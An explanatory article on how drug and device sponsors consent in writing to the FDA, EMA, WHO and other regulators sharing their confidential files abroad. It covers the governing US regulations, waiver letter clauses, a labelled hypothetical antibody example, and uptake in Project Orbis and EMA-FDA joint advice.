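# Company consent to regulators sharing confidential files, from drug and device waivers to AI evaluation results

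## What a sponsor waiver is and when a regulator needs one

Before a company may sell a new medicine, it must give a government regulator a long file of evidence, much of it unpublished, and the law requires the regulator to keep parts of that file secret. A sponsor waiver is the company's written permission for the regulator to share the secret parts with a named authority in another country. The "sponsor" is the company that submits the file and is responsible for it. Makers of medical devices sign these waivers too, and official texts also call them "authorizations" or "consents".

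Every waiver involves a sponsor, a home regulator and a foreign regulator. The home regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), holds the file, and the foreign regulator wants to see it, typically because it is reviewing the same product or expects to do so soon. FDA wanted such exchanges because it blamed limits on sharing data across borders for the significantly different times that two early biotechnology drugs, Amgen's Neupogen and Chiron's Proleukin, took to win approval in Europe and the United States. It gave that explanation in 1993, according to Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*, a trade-press report on the rule that still governs these exchanges.

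The question of when regulators may share a company's confidential information now arises for AI as well as medicine. Government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can learn things about a model that its developer would rather keep private, and they too have counterparts abroad. Drug regulators have had written rules on such sharing for three decades.

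### Two kinds of secret in one file

Suppose a company applies to FDA to sell an antibody for a kidney disease. Its file contains the full, unpublished results of a clinical trial, which a rival would like to read. These results are confidential commercial information. The file also contains a trade secret, which is the company's description of how it grows the cells that make the antibody, including the nutrients, the temperatures and when the cells are harvested.

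FDA defines trade secrets and confidential commercial information in part 20 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Public Information*, the government's online edition, gives the wording in force on 17 August 2026. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a firm uses to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to the productive process, so trial results are not trade secrets, however valuable they are. Confidential commercial information is a wider class that covers valuable data that a business uses and that its owner would customarily hold in strict confidence.

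Protection depends on what the information is. Marking a page "confidential" does not turn its contents into either kind of secret, and it places no obligation on FDA. Protected information stays protected when it appears in FDA's own documents. So a foreign regulator that asks only for the assessment report, the FDA reviewers' written evaluation of the file, is still asking for the company's secrets wherever the reviewers used the unpublished data.

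### Open to one authority, closed to everyone else

Under FDA's rule of uniform access, once the agency properly discloses a record to one member of the public, every other member may have it too. For almost twenty years, this rule blocked confidential exchanges with other governments. According to FDA's *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995), the agency expressly declined to make an exception for foreign governments when it wrote its regulations under the Freedom of Information Act (the US law on public access to government records) in 1974. A foreign regulator therefore had the same access as a newspaper or a competing manufacturer. FDA could send it full summaries of safety and effectiveness data for approved drugs and selected summaries for some drugs still under study or review, which the agency thought at the time would be enough.

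By 1992 FDA had changed its mind and proposed a rule under which foreign officials would no longer count as members of the public. Pink Sheet's *FDA Could Share "Confidential" Information With Foreign Governments* reports that the proposal covered pending and approved applications for drugs, devices, biological products and food additives, as well as FDA's own reviews of them. FDA issued the final rule in November 1993. Under the current text, a disclosure to foreign officials does not trigger uniform access, so the antibody file stays closed to the public and to competitors after FDA sends it abroad.

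Some critics wanted anything that governments exchange to be public. FDA replied in 1995 that companies would then refuse to permit exchanges, or even stop submitting confidential information. It is easy to believe that they would refuse, since a company has little reason to sign a letter letting one foreign regulator see its file if its rivals get the file too. The prediction that they would stop submitting information seems overstated for drug applications, because a company that withholds its data gets no approval.

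The permission is narrow. FDA's template letter, *Model Owner's Authorization*, has blanks for one recipient and one stated purpose. FDA's staff guide, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), treats it as unauthorised for a recipient to pass the information to another foreign agency, to another US agency, or, within the same foreign government, to a different branch that has not promised FDA secrecy.

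### The steps in 21 CFR 20.89

21 CFR 20.89 governs what FDA may tell foreign officials. It keeps the 1974 position that foreign officials have the same status as any member of the public, except where the section provides otherwise. The exception for confidential commercial information covers only officials who "perform counterpart functions" to FDA, and only exchanges that are part of cooperative law enforcement or regulatory efforts. A foreign trade ministry seeking an industrial advantage would meet neither condition.

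The foreign agency must first give FDA a written statement establishing that it has the authority to protect confidential information from public disclosure, and a written promise not to disclose what it receives. The promise ends only if the sponsor permits disclosure in writing or FDA confirms in writing that the information is no longer confidential. Without this commitment from the foreign agency, FDA may not send the confidential file, even if the sponsor has signed a waiver.

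A confidentiality commitment is a general arrangement between two agencies and does not determine whether any particular file will be shared. FDA's *International Arrangements* describes it as a legal framework that must be in place before FDA shares non-public information, but that never requires FDA to share. According to the FDA staff guide, foreign counterparts have agreed to report a suspected or confirmed breach within one day of discovering it, and FDA may halt all sharing while it investigates. The guide also warns FDA staff that the owner of improperly disclosed information may sue them and the agency for damages, and that they may face criminal penalties. Staff therefore have good reason to prefer sharing a file when its owner has consented in writing.

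Once the commitment exists, FDA must make at least one of three findings. The simplest is that the sponsor has given a waiver, meaning written authorisation for the disclosure.

FDA may instead find that public health would benefit if the foreign government knew about a product's safety, efficacy or quality, or what an investigation has found. By itself, this ground is very wide, because nearly everything in a drug file concerns safety, efficacy or quality. Section 20.89 does not require FDA to ask the sponsor before sharing or to notify it afterwards. The ground is slightly narrower than the one for US states, since FDA may also share a file with a state government because the state can use its regulatory powers faster than FDA can. Section 20.89 has no such provision for foreign governments.

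FDA's practice limits the public-health ground more than the rule's wording does. In the preamble to a later amendment, in the Federal Register (2000), FDA reported that it had almost always had the sponsor's consent when it disclosed confidential commercial information to foreign governments. Most of the exchanges had been with other developed countries, and they had generally helped the sponsor by easing decisions on its product. FDA said that asking for consent might be inappropriate when the sponsor may have committed fraud or misrepresentation, or when FDA wants to give a foreign government the results of an investigation for that government's own regulatory work. It also refused to promise that it would notify sponsors after a disclosure, since a notice could warn a manufacturer that enforcement was coming. This account is FDA's own, gives no figures and is now a quarter of a century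 old, but it shows that FDA treats the waiver as its normal route for sharing confidential commercial information, although the law would sometimes let it do without one.

The last possible finding concerns a foreign scientist who visits FDA for a joint review or a long-term cooperative training programme. The scientist must work on FDA's premises, FDA must keep physical control of the information, and the review must be in the interest of public health. The scientist must also sign a personal promise of confidentiality and confirm in writing that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. Under these conditions, the scientist may see even trade secrets where the joint work requires it.

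Officials below the head of the agency can make some of these decisions. FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) delegates the power to disclose under § 20.89 in a list of 96 entries, most of which name a director and one or more deputies. Each official may approve a single disclosure or a series. The regulation does not require them to approve any disclosure, even when the sponsor has agreed.

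### Why trade secrets depend on the signature

The public-health finding does not allow FDA to share trade secrets. Under § 20.89(c)(2), FDA may give a foreign government trade secrets about manufacturing methods and processes only with the express written authorisation of whoever submitted them. The regulation's only exception is the visiting scientist. FDA cannot add others that section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on these products, prohibits, because a regulation cannot override a statute.

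The prohibition also limits what FDA can share with other federal departments. Departments such as Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission routinely ask FDA's drug centre for non-public information, according to a procedure that FDA (2002) wrote for the centre's staff. Under the current eCFR text, FDA may give other departments non-public records if they agree in writing not to pass them on, but it may share trade secrets protected by section 301(j) only as that section allows.

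If the antibody company refuses to sign, FDA may still send its trial results abroad on public-health grounds, but the law protects its cell-growing process much more strongly. The company can also consent to sharing the trial results but not the process, and FDA would then have to redact the manufacturing passages before sending anything.

In 2012 Congress gave FDA a limited power to share trade secrets with foreign governments without the sponsor's consent, under section 708(c) of the Act (§ 379(c) in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title). FDA must first certify that the foreign government has both the authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect them, and only the Commissioner may do so. The foreign government must also agree in writing to keep the information from disclosure until the sponsor permits it or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency. FDA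 may then use the power in only two circumstances. It may share information about the inspection of a facility, if the foreign government could otherwise obtain that information and will use it solely for civil regulatory purposes. It may also share trade secrets as part of an investigation, or to alert the other government that one may be needed, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Neither circumstance covers two regulators who want to review a promising new drug together. FDA has also delegated this power less widely than the power to share ordinary confidential information. FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) delegates it in 20 entries, compared with 96 for ordinary confidential information.

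### International organisations

Until 2000, the exception for confidential commercial information covered only foreign governments. FDA discovered this limit when it could not give an inspection report to the Pan American Health Organization, the regional body of the World Health Organization (WHO), during a fatal contamination incident. It amended § 20.89 to let international organisations receive such information on the same terms as governments.

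FDA narrowed the amendment in response to objections from drug companies and a trade association. An eligible organisation must have been created by a law, treaty or other governmental act, and its work must include harmonising product standards or coordinating public health. Private and non-governmental bodies do not qualify. The confidentiality commitment must cover both the organisation and the individual official who receives the file.

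The companies worried mainly that an organisation with many member states would pass a file on to those states. FDA answered in the Federal Register that a recipient may not redisclose the information to any government without written permission from the sponsor or written confirmation from FDA that the information is no longer confidential. If an organisation plans from the start to pass a file to a government, both the organisation and the government must give FDA commitments. FDA added that it would stop cooperating with an organisation that broke its commitments, and that the President could withdraw the legal immunities that bodies such as WHO have in the United States.

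Consent matters more when FDA shares information with international organisations than when it shares with other governments, though for confidential commercial information the difference is mostly in what FDA has announced. The agency said it would disclose information to international organisations only with the submitter's consent "in almost all instances". It declined a commenter's request to make consent an absolute requirement, so it can still disclose without consent on public-health grounds. FDA did not object to sponsors making their own arrangements with an organisation, and thought this was the practical course in some cases.

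The 2012 statute allows FDA to share trade secrets with foreign governments without the company's consent. Under FDA's staff guide, a supranational body such as the European Medicines Agency may count as a foreign government agency, but WHO and its regional offices are listed as international organisations. On that classification, the statute does not cover WHO, which would need the company's letter to see how the antibody is made unless it sent a scientist to work inside FDA.

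### Commitments with European regulators

A waiver addressed to FDA covers only the information FDA holds. Foreign regulators keep their own copies of a sponsor's file under their own secrecy laws, and the commitments they have exchanged with FDA partly show how they handle consent.

*FDA, EU Regulators Agree to Share Unredacted Inspection Reports* (Johnson, Wright and colleagues, 2017) reported in August 2017 that FDA had signed a new commitment with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, and DG SANTE, the European Commission's health directorate. In the half that FDA signed, it recognises that EMA and DG SANTE have authority to send it non-public information about EU medicines, before and after marketing, for cooperative regulatory or enforcement work. No clause requires the company to agree before the information is sent. The commitment mentions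 the owner's written authorisation elsewhere, as one of the ways FDA could later become free to make the information public.

Companies may still have a say over what EMA sends. The commitment also doesn't mention consent for files that FDA sends to Europe, yet FDA's authority to send them rests on § 20.89, where the three findings still apply. The signatories also stated that they did not intend to create legal rights or obligations, so the commitment doesn't change any consent requirements in European law or EMA's own policies. It does affect trade secrets, because it records that the FDA Commissioner has certified both European bodies under the 2012 statute.

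Regulators differ most clearly on onward sharing. Under the European side's own commitment, which FDA publishes, EMA and DG SANTE may pass FDA's information to the medicines regulators of EU member states. They must keep FDA promptly informed and tell the recipients that the material is non-public. A company should therefore expect that national regulators may see its file too, even if the waiver names only EMA. Spain's medicines agency, which has a separate commitment with FDA, accepted a much stricter term. If it needs to share something based on FDA's information with Spain's regional authorities, it will describe the matter in general terms, redact anything non-public and get FDA's agreement to the text first. The British regulator has also given a commitment, and FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency* again cites § 20.89 as the authority for what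 FDA sends it. British access to an FDA file therefore still depends on one of the three findings.

### One application, route by route

In the antibody example, the application is still pending at FDA, and a foreign regulator has begun its own review of the drug. That regulator, whose confidentiality commitment is on file, asks FDA for the unpublished trial results, the draft assessment report and the description of how the company grows its cells.

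If the company signs a letter that covers all of this, FDA may send everything unredacted to that regulator for the purpose stated in the letter. If the letter leaves out manufacturing, FDA sends the trial results and a version of the assessment with the passages about the manufacturing process blacked out.

If the company refuses to sign and the foreign regulator wants the file only to save itself some work, FDA would probably redact everything that belongs to the company and share the rest of its draft assessment as an internal document. FDA has not needed a formal written commitment to share such documents since 2000. The redacted draft's usefulness would depend on how much of it is the reviewers' own reasoning. An FDA official could perhaps argue for sharing the company's information on the public-health ground, because public health gains when a second regulator is well informed. The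 wording of that ground would allow the argument, but FDA's stated practice weighs against it.

But if FDA's reviewers notice cases of liver failure in the trial, and the company is also giving the drug to patients in the other country, FDA may find that disclosure serves public health and send the trial results and its own analysis without asking the company. It still cannot include the cell-growing process.

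The foreign regulator could also send a scientist to FDA for a joint review. The scientist could read the trial results at FDA's offices, and the process description if the review required it, but could not take the papers home.

Suppose instead that FDA inspectors find contaminated vials at a factory, and their report describes the manufacturing process in detail. If the Commissioner has certified the foreign government, FDA may send it the report, including trade secrets, provided that the government could otherwise have obtained the information and will use it only for civil regulatory purposes. Without that certification, FDA may still warn the foreign regulator about the contamination on public-health grounds, but it may reveal how the company makes the drug only with the company's signed consent or to a visiting scientist.

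Finally, WHO asks for the same file because several health ministries want its advice on the antibody. FDA would need commitments covering WHO and the official who receives the file, and it says it would almost certainly ask the company first. FDA could send WHO the process description only with the company's written authorisation. If WHO then wanted to give the file to one of the ministries, that ministry would have to make its own commitment to FDA, and WHO would need the company's permission again unless the first authorisation already covered it.

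## What the letters say, clause by clause

Suppose that the antibody company decides to sign. Call it Tarnwick Biologics and its drug velnorimab, and let the foreign regulator be Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines agency. On its own letterhead, Tarnwick fills in FDA's model letter. In shortened wording, and without the model's list of statutes, the result would read:

> To the US Food and Drug Administration
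>
> Tarnwick Biologics owns the trade secrets relating to velnorimab. We authorise FDA to share any data or information regarding application BLA 700999 with Swissmedic, solely for the purpose of Swissmedic's review of our application to sell velnorimab in Switzerland. FDA need not delete confidential commercial information or trade secrets. We will hold FDA harmless for any injury that this sharing causes. We are sending a copy of this letter to Swissmedic.
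>
> Ines Maddox, Vice President for Regulatory Affairs

A BLA, or biologics licence application, is the kind of application that FDA requires for antibodies.

### The clauses of FDA's model

Maddox signs for the owner of the information. She confirms she has authority to consent on Tarnwick's behalf and adds her contact details so that FDA can check. FDA's regulation requires permission from whoever submitted a trade secret, whereas the model letter is written for the secret's owner. The submitter and the owner are usually the same company, but not if Tarnwick makes velnorimab under licence and another firm owns the process.

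The letter names one recipient, so FDA could not rely on it to send the file to Australia. Tarnwick sent Swissmedic a copy so that the Swiss reviewers would know what they may now ask for.

Tarnwick chooses the words that follow "solely for the purpose of", which is its main chance to limit what happens to the file. The wording above covers the Swiss review of one application. If Tarnwick wrote "regulatory cooperation on velnorimab" instead, FDA and Swissmedic could keep exchanging the company's secrets for as long as the drug exists.

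The model's description of the information is much less precise. "Any data or information" regarding an application covers the trial results and the cell-growing process. It has no cut-off date, so it seems to include material that Tarnwick submits after signing, such as its answers to FDA reviewers' questions about a weak point in the trial. FDA may send all of this unredacted, which saves its staff work.

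The hold-harmless clause means, roughly, that Tarnwick will not make FDA pay for an injury that arises from sharing the file with the named recipient. Tarnwick could still seek damages if FDA sent the file to the wrong agency by mistake. The outcome is less clear if a Swissmedic employee leaked the file. Tarnwick could blame the employee, but FDA could reply that the injury arose from sharing that Tarnwick had authorised.

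### Three other texts

A company that wants joint advice from EMA and FDA on a drug in development gives its consent in the letter it sends both agencies to request the advice, rather than on a separate form. EMA and FDA's *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice (Human Medicinal Products)* (2021) requires the letter to explicitly authorise the agencies' "comprehensive exchange of all information relevant to the product", including trade secrets. This authorisation covers what either agency sends the other, whereas Tarnwick's covers only what FDA sends. The company must give it before knowing whether the agencies will accept the request. Either may decline, and the principles have no rule on whether the authorisation then lapses. EMA and FDA's *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice (Animal Drug Products)* (2024) has almost the same wording, but defines trade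 secrets by EU law as well as US statute.

Project Orbis is an FDA programme in which regulators in several countries review a cancer drug at about the same time. The company's waiver is called a Sponsor Authorization Letter. According to FDA's *Project Orbis*, the company must write a separate letter for each partner agency it wants to take part, up to eight in all. FDA also prescribes the wording of the purpose and the scope, which the general model leaves partly to the company. Each letter covers one application. According to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must send a new letter for each supplement, which is a later application to change an approved drug, for example to add a new use. The Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also wants a copy of the letter to FDA in the Australian application.

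WHO's forms are for countries whose regulators have few staff. *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (WHO, 2018) lets such a regulator use the full reports of a more experienced one, which WHO calls a "stringent regulatory authority" (a term it is replacing with "WHO Listed Authority"). The company consents on a form called Appendix 3A, parts of which closely match FDA's model.

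| Text | Who may receive the information | Purpose | Information covered | Reach of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA model letter | One named foreign agency or international organisation | Written in by the company | Any data or information on a numbered application | No end date or renewal rule |
| EMA and FDA joint advice | Each agency, from the other | Advice on a drug in development | All information relevant to the product | One request for advice |
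| FDA letter for Project Orbis | One partner agency | Review by FDA and that agency | Any data or information on a numbered application | One application or supplement |
| WHO Appendix 3A | Named contacts at national regulators and WHO | Registration under the WHO procedure | All quality, non-clinical and clinical data, inspection and assessment information, and other documents reasonably requested | One product, in the countries named |

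All of these give consent case by case. FDA uses a standing consent for HIV medicines under the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the US programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. In the PEPFAR letter, the company lets FDA share with WHO everything in the PEPFAR applications that the company "has submitted, or will submit". The company can exclude any application by notifying FDA at the time of the agency's decision on it. The company also agrees that FDA and WHO may publish eleven items about each product, including factory addresses and shelf life, and that FDA may post the signed letter online.

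A standing consent covers a company's new HIV drug unless the company excludes it, whereas under Orbis the company has not consented for a supplement until it sends a letter. In the request accompanying the PEPFAR letter, FDA cites the rule on trade secrets as its reason for asking permission to share with WHO.

### Two owners, two permissions

Tarnwick owns the trial data and manufacturing details that a regulator's report on velnorimab would contain, while the regulator owns the report itself. WHO has one form for the company's information and another for the report.

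In Appendix 3A, the company authorises the experienced regulator to share the company's information with the national regulator and WHO. In Appendix 3B, the company asks the experienced regulator for permission to share that regulator's non-public documents, such as its assessment reports and final inspection reports. If EMA has approved velnorimab and Tarnwick wants to sell it in a country that takes part in the WHO procedure, Tarnwick would use 3A to let EMA give the national regulator the confidential data behind EMA's assessment, and 3B to ask EMA whether Tarnwick may hand over the assessment report.

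Either owner can block a transfer. If Tarnwick does not sign 3A, EMA may not share Tarnwick's data under the procedure. If EMA refuses the request in 3B, Tarnwick may not pass on the report, even though Tarnwick supplied most of the facts in it. Tarnwick could still send its own data to the national regulator, but the regulator would have to evaluate the data without the EMA reasoning it joined the procedure to get.

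EMA is the less likely of the two to refuse. According to the example of its position that WHO printed in 2018, EMA does not object when companies use its final reports to support applications elsewhere. It issues a "no objection statement" on request, normally within 10 days. The company must name each national regulator that will receive the reports, and must redact personal information. WHO leaves other experienced regulators to set their own conditions, so their permission may be harder to get.

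Although 3A authorises sharing without deletions, WHO's instructions allow some. The company and the experienced regulator should agree on the content of a report before sharing it, and they may mask highly confidential sentences if they can fully justify it. The national regulator must be able to see what kind of information is missing and how much. This seems a sensible compromise, because a reviewer who knows that a passage on impurities is missing can ask the company about it.

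WHO uses other forms for products it has assessed itself, a process called prequalification. The company completes a separate copy of the consent form in WHO (2016) for each country. If WHO's file includes another regulator's report, that regulator must also consent in writing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO wrote a much broader form, *Consent of applicants/manufacturers of a vaccine or a pharmaceutical product*, dated February 2021. By signing it once, a company let WHO share its file with regulators in all the countries taking part in COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. The company also agreed to hold WHO harmless, a promise the 2016 form does not contain.

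### Secrets that belong to a supplier or licensor

Tarnwick may not own every secret in its application. Suppose it grows its cells in a nutrient mix from a supplier that keeps the recipe secret from Tarnwick. The supplier can give the recipe directly to FDA in a drug master file, a confidential submission that supports other companies' applications. FDA cannot open a master file without a letter of authorisation from the file's holder (Johnson, 2026, *Letters of Authorization*, FDA slides). That letter lets Tarnwick's application rely on the recipe, but it does not give permission to send the recipe abroad.

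Read literally, "any data or information" regarding Tarnwick's application might include the recipe. But Tarnwick cannot consent to sharing a secret it does not own, and the supplier, not Tarnwick, submitted the recipe to FDA. FDA would have to leave the recipe out of what it sends to Swissmedic or get a second waiver from the supplier.

A licensed process is harder to deal with. If Tarnwick describes another firm's process in its own application, Tarnwick is the submitter, so its signature might satisfy the regulation but break its contract with the licensor. Tarnwick would also be wrong to sign as the owner, and FDA would have no obvious way of knowing that it wasn't. The only real safeguard is for Tarnwick to check its licence before it signs.

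WHO deals with this problem more openly in its forms. The 2016 consent form limits sharing to data that the company or WHO owns. The company must list anyone else's data in an annex, and WHO needs the owners' agreement before sharing it. The 2018 procedure also reduces how much of a supplier's information has to be shared. The company generally submits only the open part of the master file on a drug's active ingredient, which is the part the supplier is willing to show its customers.

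A waiver can also let a company share information with a regulator without revealing it to a business partner. Fiji's regulator requires evidence about a medicine that public summaries do not contain, such as the exact quantities of its ingredients and its approved manufacturing sites. The local supplier has to provide this evidence, but the medicine's Australian sponsor may refuse to give it to the supplier. Under the Fiji Ministry of Health and Medical Services' *Supplier request for Sponsor to authorise sharing of TGA regulatory information* (2025), the supplier can give the sponsor a template letter, which the sponsor completes and sends to Fiji's regulator. The regulator can then get the evidence directly from the TGA without the supplier seeing it.

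### What the letters leave out

FDA's model letter has no clause on expiry, withdrawal, onward sharing, remedies after a leak, or telling the company what FDA sent. The recipient's confidentiality commitment covers some of these matters. For Tarnwick, that is the commitment Swissmedic signed in May 2025.

Tarnwick's permission has no end date, though it presumably runs out when the Swiss review is over. A letter for a single application can remain in use for a long time. In Project Orbis, for example, FDA and its partners may continue to discuss an application after approving it. Swissmedic's commitment sets no end date for the permission or for Swissmedic's promise of secrecy, but Swissmedic has agreed to destroy FDA's information once it no longer needs it for official purposes.

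Under WHO's *Confidential disclosure agreement*, its duty of confidentiality to companies lasts five years from the date of disclosure. A manufacturing process can remain valuable for much longer. The national regulators in the same procedure promise secrecy with no time limit, so on paper a company's process is protected for longer at a small national agency than at WHO's headquarters.

FDA's model letter offers little guidance for a company that wants to withdraw its consent. FDA does have a template for withdrawing permission, *Withdrawal of Letter of Authorization*, but it is for holders of drug master files. Tarnwick could presumably cancel its waiver by writing to FDA. FDA could then no longer rely on the waiver for further disclosures, although it might still send trial results on public-health grounds. Swissmedic would not have to return what it already held.

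WHO's *National regulatory authority participation agreement and undertaking* (2016) has clearer terms for withdrawal. A company can withdraw a particular product from the procedure, and the national regulator must then stop using the information and promptly destroy it, except for copies that its archiving rules require it to keep.

The commitments place more limits on onward sharing. Swissmedic has agreed to limit access to employees and officials who need the information for their work, unless FDA authorises wider access in writing. That clause does not require FDA to ask Tarnwick first, though FDA would still have to follow its own rules on trade secrets. WHO has more freedom, because its agreement with companies lets it pass their information to regulators in its member states if those regulators accept similar confidentiality duties.

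The Fijian template covers onward sharing in the letter itself. The sponsor forbids disclosure to any other party, and Fiji's Ministry of Health and Medical Services leaves a space for further conditions. The sponsor can also specify that the information be used only for supply by one authorised supplier. FDA's model could easily include a similar space for further conditions.

After a leak, Tarnwick would depend heavily on the two agencies. Swissmedic has promised FDA, not Tarnwick, to report a breach and assess how serious it is, but the promise is expressly not legally binding. Under its staff guide, FDA would ask Swissmedic to notify Tarnwick, without identifying the employee responsible or whoever received the information. If Tarnwick asked FDA for the recipient's name, FDA staff would have to consult the agency's lawyers, internal investigators and international office. FDA's sample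 notice comes with a copy of the leaked records, so Tarnwick might find out what had leaked but not who had it, which is what it would most need to know if the recipient were a competitor. FDA would at least ask for written confirmation that the recipient had destroyed or returned the information.

The guide offers companies less when FDA is the source of the leak. If FDA improperly disclosed a Swiss document about velnorimab, it would ask Swissmedic to contact Tarnwick, but would not have to contact Tarnwick directly. With WHO, by contrast, a company has its own agreement to enforce. In a dispute, the company and WHO must first try conciliation and then accept the result of arbitration, though WHO keeps its immunity from national courts.

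Tarnwick would also have no right to know what FDA had sent. The model provides for sending Swissmedic a copy of the letter, but not for sending Tarnwick a list of the shared documents. The Swiss commitment does not fill this gap. If a court or legislature tried to obtain the file, Swissmedic promises to tell FDA, not Tarnwick. Under WHO's procedure, a national regulator must also notify the company of such a demand and give the company or the regulator that supplied the information a chance to object.

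In Project Orbis, TGA generally uses FDA's assessment documents in place of its own evaluation report, and does not give those documents to the sponsor. A sponsor may therefore consent to the exchange and not receive from TGA the main analysis behind an Australian decision. WHO's 2018 procedure is better in this respect, because the company helps settle the content of a report before anyone shares it.

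### Tarnwick's letter in use

With Maddox's letter on file, FDA may send Swissmedic everything it asked for except the nutrient recipe, which stays behind until the supplier consents.

The letter does not allow Swissmedic to give the trial data to the Swiss authority that sets drug prices, even if that authority asks for it. Setting a price is not part of reviewing the application, and Swissmedic has agreed to keep the information among its own staff. The letter also does not allow Swissmedic to send its own review to FDA. Tarnwick would have to arrange that permission under Swiss rules.

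A year later, Tarnwick asks FDA to approve velnorimab for children, and Swissmedic wants to see the new data. Tarnwick could argue either way about whether these data "regard" the original application. But FDA's model letter has a blank for a supplement's number, and Project Orbis requires a new letter for each supplement, so a careful official would ask Tarnwick to sign a new one.

Next, suppose doctors report liver failure in patients after Switzerland has approved the drug. The purpose stated in the letter ended with the Swiss review, so FDA would need a new waiver or a legal route that doesn't require consent. For information about the manufacturing process, that route could be the 2012 statute, since the Commissioner has certified Swissmedic.

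Tarnwick could have written a tighter letter that left out the process, set an end date or asked for a list of everything FDA sent. The regulation does not forbid such terms, but FDA does not have to share a file on terms it finds inconvenient. A company has less room to bargain in Project Orbis, where FDA prescribes the wording, or in joint advice, where EMA and FDA require permission for a "comprehensive exchange".

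## Uptake in joint advice and joint cancer drug reviews

Project Orbis and joint advice are voluntary, so a company that dislikes their fixed terms can stay out. Companies that take part must sign an authorisation. Participation figures therefore give a minimum for how often companies will sign when they get a service in return. Two similar schemes, the Access Consortium and EMA's OPEN framework, also publish figures.

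### Joint advice from EMA and FDA

Before running an expensive trial, a drug developer often asks regulators whether the results could support an application. Most developers ask EMA and FDA separately, and then have to explain each agency's views to the other. Since 2005 they have also been able to ask both at once, through parallel scientific advice. The fullest account of the programme is *EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice* (Thor, Vetter and colleagues, 2023), in which four officials at the two agencies reviewed every request from 2017 to 2021.

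The company emails each agency a short request with its questions and its reasons for wanting joint advice. If both accept, the company prepares a full set of background documents, and the timetable starts when EMA confirms that the set is complete. Each agency first discusses the questions internally. They exchange preliminary comments around day 30 and meet without the company around day 35. The authorisation matters most at this stage, because the agencies are comparing their views of unpublished data. Each then sends the company written feedback, and around day 65 all three sides meet for 90 minutes. EMA sends its final advice within 10 days of that meeting, and FDA sends its minutes within 30.

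Suppose Tarnwick had asked for joint advice on 1 February, while it was planning its trial of velnorimab. At the average speeds in 2020, the agencies would have accepted the request on 14 February and the clock would have started on 22 April. On the standard timetable, the agencies would then have met each other on 27 May and met Tarnwick on 26 June. Tarnwick would have had EMA's letter by 6 July and FDA's minutes by 26 July, almost six months after it asked.

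Companies control part of the wait. In 2020, the clock started 47 to 93 days after acceptance, and companies that sent thorough documents quickly waited less. The agencies' own review averaged 79 days in six of that year's seven procedures. The other took 105 days because it ran into the August break of EMA's advice committee. Sponsors nevertheless complain that the process is unpredictable and too long, according to Citeline's *US FDA And EMA Officials Work To Boost Interest*.

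Companies made 37 requests over the five years, and the agencies accepted 26 of them (70%). The agencies abandoned none of these, but in four cases the company withdrew or never sent its documents. That left 22 completed procedures, between four and seven a year.

Of the 11 requests the agencies turned down, four came too early in development, for example before the company had begun discussing human trials with FDA. Another four involved a medical device, which was outside EMA's remit for advice at the time. Including a device no longer rules a product out. In the other three cases, one or both agencies thought joint advice was a poor option, for reasons that Thor and colleagues describe only as more varied or nuanced.

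A missing authorisation is not among the stated reasons, but this is weak evidence that companies are willing to sign. The authorisation belongs in the request letter, so a company that objected to it would have no reason to send one. If all the applicants followed the rule that EMA and FDA now publish, the companies behind 15 of the 37 requests authorised a full exchange of secrets but never completed the procedure.

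Uptake has stayed low since then. EMA's activity report for 2025 lists 5 requests for parallel advice with international regulators in 2022, 13 in 2023, 1 in 2024 and 5 in 2025, an average of six a year. These figures may include regulators other than FDA. EMA received 3,071 requests for scientific advice of all kinds in those four years, so fewer than 1% were for parallel advice. Many of the rest would not have qualified, since the agencies reserve joint advice mainly for products that meet important public health needs, such as treatments for rare diseases.

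### How Project Orbis works

Velnorimab could not enter Project Orbis, which takes only cancer drugs. FDA started the programme in May 2019 with the Australian and Canadian regulators, and the three agencies announced their first joint result that September, approving a two-drug combination for advanced endometrial cancer. Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined, followed most recently by Japan.

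FDA and the American applicant select the applications together. According to TGA, the Australian regulator, they should be clinically significant and should generally meet the criteria for FDA's priority review, a faster review for drugs that could greatly improve treatment. The company sends FDA a global submission plan and its letters for the partner agencies it wants to include. FDA then asks those agencies whether they are interested and have the staff. An agency therefore takes part only if the company includes it and the agency agrees.

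Orbis has three types of review, which differ mainly in when the company files abroad and how closely the agencies work together. FDA shares its reviews with the partner in all three, so each needs the company's authorisation.

| Type | When the company files with the partner | Meetings between agencies | Could the partner decide at about the same time as FDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within a month of filing with FDA | Joint calls, and partners attend FDA's review meetings | Possibly |
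| B | More than a month after, usually while FDA is still reviewing | Joint calls, and partners attend FDA's review meetings | No |
| C | Any time after filing with FDA | No joint calls, and partners are unlikely to attend FDA's meetings | No |

The partner also helps decide the type. TGA decides which type it can manage given its workload, and generally considers drugs for Type A only if they have exceptional clinical significance.

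Type C is the most common overall, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), a review of these programmes whose authors include staff of the drug company Eli Lilly. In Type C, the company typically files with the partner after FDA has approved the drug. In much of Orbis, therefore, FDA hands over finished work that the partner uses to make its own decision, which is not joint review in the ordinary sense.

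### How many cancer drugs went through Orbis

In the programme's first year, companies submitted 60 applications and regulators granted 38 approvals, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. De Claro, the FDA official who leads the programme, counted 80 "unique projects" in three and a half years in a 2023 presentation, *International Regulatory Collaboration*. The application figure probably counts a drug several times if its maker applied in several countries, whereas a project is one drug or one new use, regardless of how many countries the company applies in.

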